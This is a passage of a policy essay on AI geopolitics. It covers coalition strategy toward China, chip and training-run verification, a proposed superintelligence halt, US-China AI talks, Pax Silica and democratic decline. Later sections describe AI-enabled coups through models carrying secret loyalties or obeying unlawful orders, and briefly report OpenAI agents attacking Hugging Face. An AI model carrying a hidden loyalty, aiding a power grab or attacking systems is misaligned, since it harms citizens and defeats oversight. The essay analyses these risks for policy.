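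Safety rules that are hard to change also have a drawback. Amodei warns that a company with a fixed list of requirements would very likely spend most of its effort on rules that turn out not to matter, and he notes that voluntary rules are much easier to change than laws. He is probably right, but a company could also drop a voluntary rule for a bad reason.

Drexler thought that inviting the Soviet Union to take part would reassure it a little even if it refused. If it accepted, it would have a public stake in the project's success. Amodei hopes that his coalition will eventually include the whole world. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, which include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. The Chinese Communist Party would have to change how it governs to join, so it would probably see the invitation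 as a demand.

China made a counter-offer in July 2025, when it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. In November 2026 its foreign ministry urged countries not to form exclusive groups or impose ideological restrictions in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*. A coalition that admits only states with acceptable politics is more or less the kind of group the ministry opposed.

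Drexler's example of an inspectable defence was a missile shield in space. It would fire only at very large flights of missiles and couldn't tell one side's missiles from the other's. Inspectors from several countries would check the key designs, components and production steps. He thought the builders could allow this without giving the technology away, because an inspector can learn what a machine does without learning how to build one.

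Inspection works better for a satellite than for software. The owner of a defensive AI system can alter it once the inspectors leave, so either they would have to stay or the chips would have to run only versions the inspectors had approved. Current proposals mostly focus on inspecting chips and data centres instead.

### Does Amodei's coalition threaten anyone's government?

Amodei's promise to respect sovereignty covers only the coalition's members. The coalition would still try to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, and he wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear.

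Containment doesn't have to threaten a government at home. For much of the Cold War, the United States tried to stop Soviet expansion while accepting Communist Party rule in Moscow. On its own, the June essay could just about meet Drexler's last condition, but not if one also counts Amodei's earlier support for using AI to weaken autocracies from the inside. Amodei also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese reader would want to know what would stop the leading country from attacking.

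The American government has recently come closer to Drexler's wording than Amodei has. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not seeking regime change in China or "the strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. His statement is useful, but the United States gave up nothing by making it, and a later official could reverse it.

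Taiwan is a further difficulty, because Beijing claims the island but doesn't govern it. Drexler's condition, read literally, protects only a government's control over territory it already holds. Helping Taiwan defend itself therefore wouldn't violate the condition, but Beijing would certainly reject that reading.

### How verification might work

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors have something physical to count. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain how inspectors would count the chips. MIRI is an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

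The first step is to find the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track from the factory. Governments would look for those already sold by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, spying, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

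Next, the chips would go into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect small companies and universities as well as large companies. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. The proposal would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the ban would cover new runs well below today's frontier.

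The limit on unmonitored chips is so low because a small hidden cluster could quickly break the monitoring rule. As a rough estimate, if an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² calculations in about a week. They would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

That protection would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. They therefore want to restrict some AI research as well as chips. Otherwise, Drexler's worry about a hacker in a basement, which specialised chips have made less urgent, would become more urgent again.

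Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a training run. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were working on. The developer would give a record of the whole run to inspectors, who would repeat parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a developer secretly used a share *f* of its declared chips for forbidden training, and inspectors checked *k* chips at random, they would catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 1% of the chips misused, checking 300 would give about a 95% chance, provided the test always detected misuse. But inspectors would miss chips in a secret data centre, because they would sample only declared ones.

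| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | Roughly how many chips a country has | Usable now, though smuggled chips are missing |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the largest data centres are | Usable now, but weaker for small or disguised sites |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Possible now if governments allow it |
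| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether people are doing forbidden research | Usable now, but weaker where people fear their government |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declared run followed the rules | Needs more development and testing |
| Chips that report their own use | What a chip is doing, without a visit | Early stage |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) is cautiously optimistic. It finds that states could eventually use six largely independent verification methods, so the system could still work if one failed. But engineers had yet to build or seriously test many of the devices these methods need. Scher and colleagues are similarly cautious about remote checks, and say that with current technology inspectors have to know where the chips are and be able to reach them.

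Export controls could weaken the verification that a later agreement would need by encouraging China to design and make its own chips. While China buys foreign chips, the democracies can learn a lot about its supply from sales records. They will know much less about the chips it produces itself.

### Openness that reassures and openness that leaks

Drexler wanted the leading institutions to be "as open as possible, consistent with their mission", but his plan also involved keeping the details of the first assemblers secret. He did not resolve the conflict between the two aims.

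*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that many agreements are never reached because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker. Iraq complained in the 1990s that UN weapons inspectors were spying for the United States, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had used the inspections to collect intelligence.

In AI, an inspector who reads the training code could learn methods that would save a follower months. Access to a model's parameters would be worse. Even a list of data centres would be useful to someone planning sabotage. The leader has more secrets worth stealing, so it has more to lose from mutual inspection than the follower does. It will therefore prefer light inspections, which leave the follower suspicious.

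Nuclear experts have worked on a partial solution. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed equipment that tested the material in a sealed container and showed only whether it passed, without revealing the design of the weapon it came from. For AI, rivals could build a computer they both trusted, which would repeat part of a training run and report only whether the run followed the rules. But the United States and Russia never put the nuclear equipment into routine use, and software gives either side more places to hide tampering.

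A coalition can be open in some ways while giving away very little. It could publish how many chips it has and when it plans its largest training runs, and warn others about accidents. This would help prevent false alarms, though it wouldn't prove that the coalition had no secret project.

### Sharing benefits

Amodei wants members of the coalition to share the gains from AI. They could, for example, approve new medicines under common rules, so that companies could test AI-designed drugs faster. He also thinks coordination could help bring the benefits to developing countries. Sharing the gains would give neutral states a good reason to join, but it would do little to reassure a rival that stayed outside while its trading partners joined.

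The best evidence comes from nuclear power, which Amodei has used as a comparison. Atoms for Peace led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and nearly every country has joined. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States.

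Researchers disagree about which result is more typical. *Spreading Temptation* (Matthew Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) replied that countries with nuclear power programmes have rarely gone on to build weapons, partly because they had more to lose from sanctions.

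If Miller is right, a coalition could share access to AI models fairly safely as long as it ran them on its own computers and could cut off anyone who misused them. But a government wary of dependence would see the coalition's ability to cut off access as a threat. Gorbachev's objection to Reagan's missile-defence offer also applies here, because it is hard to believe a country's promise to share AI's benefits when it won't sell the chips.

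### Putting defence first

A coalition could also put its effort into technologies that protect people without giving anyone a new way to attack. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for something like this under the name "d/acc", short mainly for "defensive acceleration".

Secure programming languages are a good example. Many security flaws come from programs that mishandle memory, and some languages automatically prevent most of these mistakes. Google began writing more of the new code for its Android phone system in these languages, and reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Nobody can attack a rival with a safer programming language, and anyone can use these languages for free. But the improvement took five years, much longer than any current lead in AI models.

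Automatic repair of existing software is faster, though attackers can use the same tools to find flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and fixed 43 of them. The finalists agreed to publish their systems so that defenders everywhere could use them.

Fixing software that the whole world uses might be the best reassurance available, because it protects Chinese hospitals as well as American ones. Intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so that they can spy on other countries, and a government that had every flaw fixed would lose those opportunities. A rival has more reason to believe a gesture that requires the leader to give something up.

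Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. They expect some AI-enabled weapons, possibly biological ones, to be cheap to use and nearly impossible to stop. Even in computer security, they think attackers will probably be ahead at first. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but defensive work is no less valuable in the meantime.

### What Drexler thinks now

Drexler now puts much more weight on shared gains than he did in 1986. In a 2018 talk he described "Paretotopian" goals, a name that combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that helps some people and harms nobody. He argued that if technology is about to increase the world's resources enormously, rivals can gain far more by securing that growth than by fighting over shares.

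Suppose two rivals have equal wealth, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. If AI makes their combined wealth about a thousand times larger and they share it equally, each gets ten doublings. A country that seized everything would get eleven. If trying and failing left a country no richer than today, it would make sense to try only with a chance of success above 10/11, or about 91%. If AI only doubled their combined wealth, sharing would bring one doubling and seizing everything two, so a chance just above 50% would be enough.

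The argument works well for wealth but less well for security. A country that becomes a thousand times richer still won't feel safe if its rival's army could conquer it. The calculation also doesn't explain how either side could be sure of getting its share later. Drexler answers that the same abundant engineering could build strong defences and reliable ways to check them.

He has developed these ideas in *AI Prospects*, an online series of essays about how countries' goals might converge. He treats advanced AI mainly as a large collection of services that people direct, rather than a single machine that someone will own first. On that view, there is less of a definite point at which someone wins, and so less to gain from racing. He has also written about using AI to examine sensitive information and report only what an inspector needs to know, which would ease the conflict between openness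 and secrecy.

In 1986, Drexler thought cooperation with the rival was optional, but it is now close to the centre of his plan. He still thinks lasting safety depends on defensive systems that protect people without threatening anyone.

### Trading the lead for a halt

Scher and colleagues propose giving up the lead altogether. Under their agreement, the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence and press other countries to join. The two would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, so China would help write the rules, a much larger role than Amodei offers it. People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

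They reject a pause by the United States alone because they think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the agreement has to cover everyone. If a country refused, the coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt that country's projects by other means.

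The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include several years of success in solving alignment problems and broad expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. Its proponents argue that such a long wait is justified because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and governments routinely take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

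Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would go without some useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets. Governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a larger risk of tyranny. They also accept that the world's existing chips would let a cheating government move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but they think fewer governments would agree to that.

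The United States may at first lose less than "giving up the lead" suggests, because it would still have the best existing models and far more chips to run them on. It would lose the chance to get further ahead, which matters most to people who think superintelligence is close and controllable and matters little to those who think nobody could control it.

The proposal handles the problem of who goes first better than the Baruch Plan did, because both sides would stop training and admit inspectors in stages, starting with small steps to build confidence. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist. President Trump has since said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

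### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though on a much smaller scale. They held their first dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Bessent called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

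Later that week Xi visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to continue. According to China's account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also expected a meeting by November. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's announcement used "artificial intelligence".

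The United States and China differ more over who should set the rules. Two days after Xinhua's announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted to keep talking to the United States but saw a central role for the United Nations (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Trump opposes global regulation, which leaves little room for such a UN role.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. But neither government had explained who would answer a warning or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

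Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. VOA points out that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems. It also recalls that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

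TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has said how it would check the new understanding. Checking it would be very hard because an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just pressed a button.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

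A Taiwanese newspaper reported that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November (聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It is unclear whether the meeting took place. The two militaries kept talking that month, meeting in Washington on crisis communications and in Shanghai on avoiding dangerous encounters, according to The Korea Times. In early December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

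## Can the democracies act together, and who keeps them in check?

The democracies cooperate on chips and supply chains, but often only under American pressure, and nothing binds them to a common policy. Drexler wrote as if they could act as one body with institutions that people trust. Trust in those institutions is even weaker than the cooperation between the democracies. By one widely used measure, American democracy declined more in 2025 than in any other year since 1789.

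### The quarrel over chip-making machines

After the Dutch government blocked ASML's EUV sales to China in 2019, Chinese chipmakers bought the company's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they spent more than $13 billion on these machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are probably running in Chinese factories. Engineers can use the machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI chips, by exposing each silicon wafer several times.

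In April 2026, American legislators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act to close this gap. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. Washington could extend the deadline by up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy still failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign companies' equipment itself.

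The rules would also cover repairs and software updates, which may matter more than new sales. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but their output would suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the bill doesn't pass.

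The Dutch case is about both sovereignty and money. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, and its finance chief says a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. Critics of the bill point out that NVIDIA is still allowed to sell some advanced chips to China. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. Even if he is right, Washington is asking a Dutch company to give up sales while letting an American one keep some. In late November the sponsors expected Congress to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill.

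Amodei calls the MATCH Act a good first step. He also wants a coalition in which each nation keeps "full authority over its own affairs". These positions conflict if the Netherlands refuses the controls and Washington imposes them anyway.

Japan would face the same deadline, although it restricted 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in 2023. South Korea has a different problem. Samsung and SK Hynix make many of their memory chips in China and need American permission to keep supplying those factories. In 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission with annual licences. Taiwan has followed American policy more closely, and in 2025 it began requiring permits for exports to Huawei and SMIC. But it resists American pressure to move much more of its chipmaking to the United States, partly because its factories give other countries a reason to defend it.

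American trade policy makes allies less willing to accept these costs. In 2025 President Trump put tariffs on goods from all of these countries. In January 2026 he threatened further tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. He dropped the threat within days, but a government that has just been threatened has less reason to give up trade with China when the United States asks.

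### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The closest thing to a standing coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched with six other countries in December 2025. It aims to secure everything AI developers need, from minerals and energy to chips. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands wasn't among the first seven but had joined by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, none of which is a democracy, had also joined by then.

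Pax Silica's members have promised very little. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the founding declaration isn't a treaty and doesn't seem to be binding. On 15 November ten members signed a second declaration in San Francisco, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the text. The signers agree that protecting sensitive technology is "a shared endeavor", and they plan working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. They also favour cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each country keeps its own export controls. The text never mentions China. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes the declaration as committing the signers to stronger safeguards against theft, but the wording doesn't go that far.

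The ten signers were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and the European Union did not sign. Taiwan didn't either, and it takes part in Pax Silica without being a signatory, presumably because most members don't recognise it as a state. The signers couldn't agree on a name for the technology. The text uses the Trump administration's term, "super intelligence", with a footnote saying that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

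Pax Silica could help the democracies keep their lead in compute, but its members haven't agreed to use any of that lead to proceed more cautiously. The San Francisco text includes no common safety tests or limits on development. In June, 35 countries signed a separate Pax Silica statement on AI, which is mostly about spreading the technology faster.

The allies' AI laws differ a good deal. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU can fine those that don't. South Korea has had a binding AI law since January 2026, Japan's law has no penalties, and the United States relies mainly on voluntary promises. European rules could restrain American companies, but they mostly apply once a company offers a model in Europe, and Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. The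 EU is also hedging. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the EU signed shortly after adopting measures to strengthen its own "technological sovereignty".

### Countries that won't choose a side

India signed the San Francisco declaration, as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports. India also buys Russian oil and weapons and belongs to BRICS, a group of large developing countries that includes China and Russia. In August 2025 the United States put a 50% tariff on many Indian goods, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil, and lowered the tariff the following February. India has good reason not to depend on either side.

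India may not count as a democracy, either. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden classes it as an autocracy in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), mainly because of pressure on the media and on critics of the government. Many people would dispute the label, because Indians still vote in very large and competitive elections, and the ruling party lost its majority in parliament in 2024.

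India makes none of the equipment that Chinese chip factories need, so the coalition could run its export controls without it, provided Indian companies didn't resell or rent chips to Chinese firms. But the coalition's research would suffer badly without India. Indonesia, which has large deposits of minerals used in chipmaking, has stayed outside Pax Silica and deals with American organisations directly. Brazil wasn't on The National's June list of members.

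A coalition could let countries such as India and Brazil join in only some of its work. They could screen DNA orders or help repair widely used software without agreeing to deny chips to China. They would probably refuse to join a coalition that demanded both.

### How democratic are the leading democracies?

V-Dem asks country experts, typically at least five for each question, to rate things like press censorship and whether the government obeys the courts. It combines their answers into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) gives the scores for the G7 group of large, rich democracies.

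| Country | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Canada | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| United Kingdom | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Italy | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| United States | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The United States fell from 20th to 51st in V-Dem's democracy ranking in a single year. Nord and colleagues now call it an electoral democracy, which holds free elections but has weaker checks on the government than a liberal democracy. They also count Britain and Italy among the countries becoming less democratic. V-Dem's steering committee, which oversees the data, puts the American score between 0.51 and 0.62. The committee finds only 36 larger one-year drops among more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789.

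Most of the American decline was in the checks that Drexler relied on. V-Dem's measure of how well Congress restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, and its measure for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The scores for elections hardly changed, but V-Dem rates elections only in the years they are held, so the 2025 scores describe the 2024 vote. The next edition will be the first to include the November 2026 midterms.

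Two other well-known ratings show much smaller falls. Freedom House, an American organisation, lowered its score for the United States from 84 to 81 out of 100 and still considers the country free. The Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10.

Some scholars distrust all ratings that depend on expert opinion. In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They suspected that experts had become gloomier instead. V-Dem researchers replied that their tests made this unlikely and that even "objective" measures involve judgement. Some critics on the American right dismiss V-Dem as "Soros-funded", referring to the financier George Soros. KTVZ (2026) lists funders including several Swedish institutions, the European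 Commission, the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation.

All three ratings show an American decline, though its size is less certain. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on opinion. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters, and he dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

### Seizing power from inside

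Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to obey. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, the legislators got inside and voted against the decree, and martial law ended after about six hours. Amodei worries that a fully automated drone army might carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would object to.

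Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), though the real figure is probably higher because commanders watch one another. If copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all act the same way, so the chance that all 20 obey rises to 90%, or nearly 100% if someone has trained the model to obey. The outcome depends heavily on who trains the model, since one that reliably refused would stop the coup.

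Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three ways to seize power with AI. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with personally loyal AI systems, someone could hide a secret loyalty in models that the government later adopts, or a few people could have sole access to the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design.

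The third route is a problem for anyone who wants a large and well-guarded lead. The further ahead the leading project is, and the fewer people who may use its best systems, the more power those people have over everyone else in their country. Security against Chinese spies can therefore make it easier to seize power at home.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and outside auditors to check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful systems. In his June essay, Amodei relies more on law. A court or a legal panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. Government agencies could no longer buy Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies, a practice that allows surveillance the law didn't anticipate. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a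 right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

These ideas are sensible, but most need Congress to pass a law and the president to obey it. An off switch controlled by a court protects nobody if the military ignores the court. Training models to refuse depends less on Congress, but it relies on the companies, which could misuse the technology themselves.

Amodei accepts this last point. He recalls the East India Company, which ruled much of India as a private business, and says that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. Karpf doubts that the outside evaluators Amodei has invited into Anthropic would help much. He expects them either to earn far less than the people they check and soon apply for jobs at the company, or to depend on money from its backers. Karpf argues that bank supervisors can do similar work only because the law requires banks to admit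 them.

### Who decides in practice

Private companies and the White House make most of the decisions about frontier models. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. A private company was setting the limits on government surveillance because Congress had not set them, though many people will be glad that Anthropic refused.

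In September Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises four layers of protection:

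1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor that checks them independently.
4. A committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and makes sure managers fix the problems.

Nothing in it slows development, and it has no formal enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering giving it legal force, but it was still voluntary in early December.

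The companies have at least accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

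The government could also use the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition and is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might be deceiving its customers, so the FTC could perhaps enforce parts of the accord indirectly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is wary of new rules that would protect the big companies from competitors. He is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump created in October to coordinate policy. The group's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the beginning of February.

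Important decisions can also depend on whom the president talks to. In November Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of smuggling NVIDIA chips to China, over the reported objections of his commerce secretary. Business Today reports that he first consulted Musk, who runs one of the companies that signed the accord.

### Are democracies still safer leaders?

Democracies have ways of correcting a bad leader that China lacks. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against many of Trump's tariffs, and an American court has even protected the Chinese company WuXi AppTec from a badly supported Pentagon listing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, outside investigators' accounts were public by the end of August. The Soviet Union, by contrast, hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for more than a decade.

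Voters and courts can also reverse a decline in democracy. Nord and colleagues find that democracy has recovered strongly in Poland and Brazil since elections removed the governments that were weakening it. In South Korea, the constitutional court removed President Yoon four months after he attempted to impose martial law, and V-Dem recorded a significant improvement there in 2025. Even after its own decline, the United States is far more democratic than China, which is near the bottom of V-Dem's index.

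These checks may be too slow for AI. The Supreme Court's ruling came about ten months after Trump announced his main tariffs, which is longer than the whole American lead in frontier models. After the ruling, he imposed a new tariff under a different law. National elections come every two years, so a company could develop a decisive system and a president could use it before the next election. American democracy weakened as much in one year as Hungary's did in about four years under Viktor Orbán.

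Checks also work badly on things people don't know about, because journalists and judges can respond only once somebody tells them. Companies keep their best models to themselves for months, and a military project could stay secret even longer.

These are still reasons to prefer a democratic leader to an autocratic one, because slow checks are better than none. But they justify less confidence than Drexler had, especially if the leader plans to keep its most powerful systems secret.

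People in other countries have even less protection. A Dutch or Japanese citizen can't vote against an American president or sit on Anthropic's board. But their governments control equipment that the American companies need, which gives them some say in how the United States uses its lead. The MATCH Act would take part of that control away.
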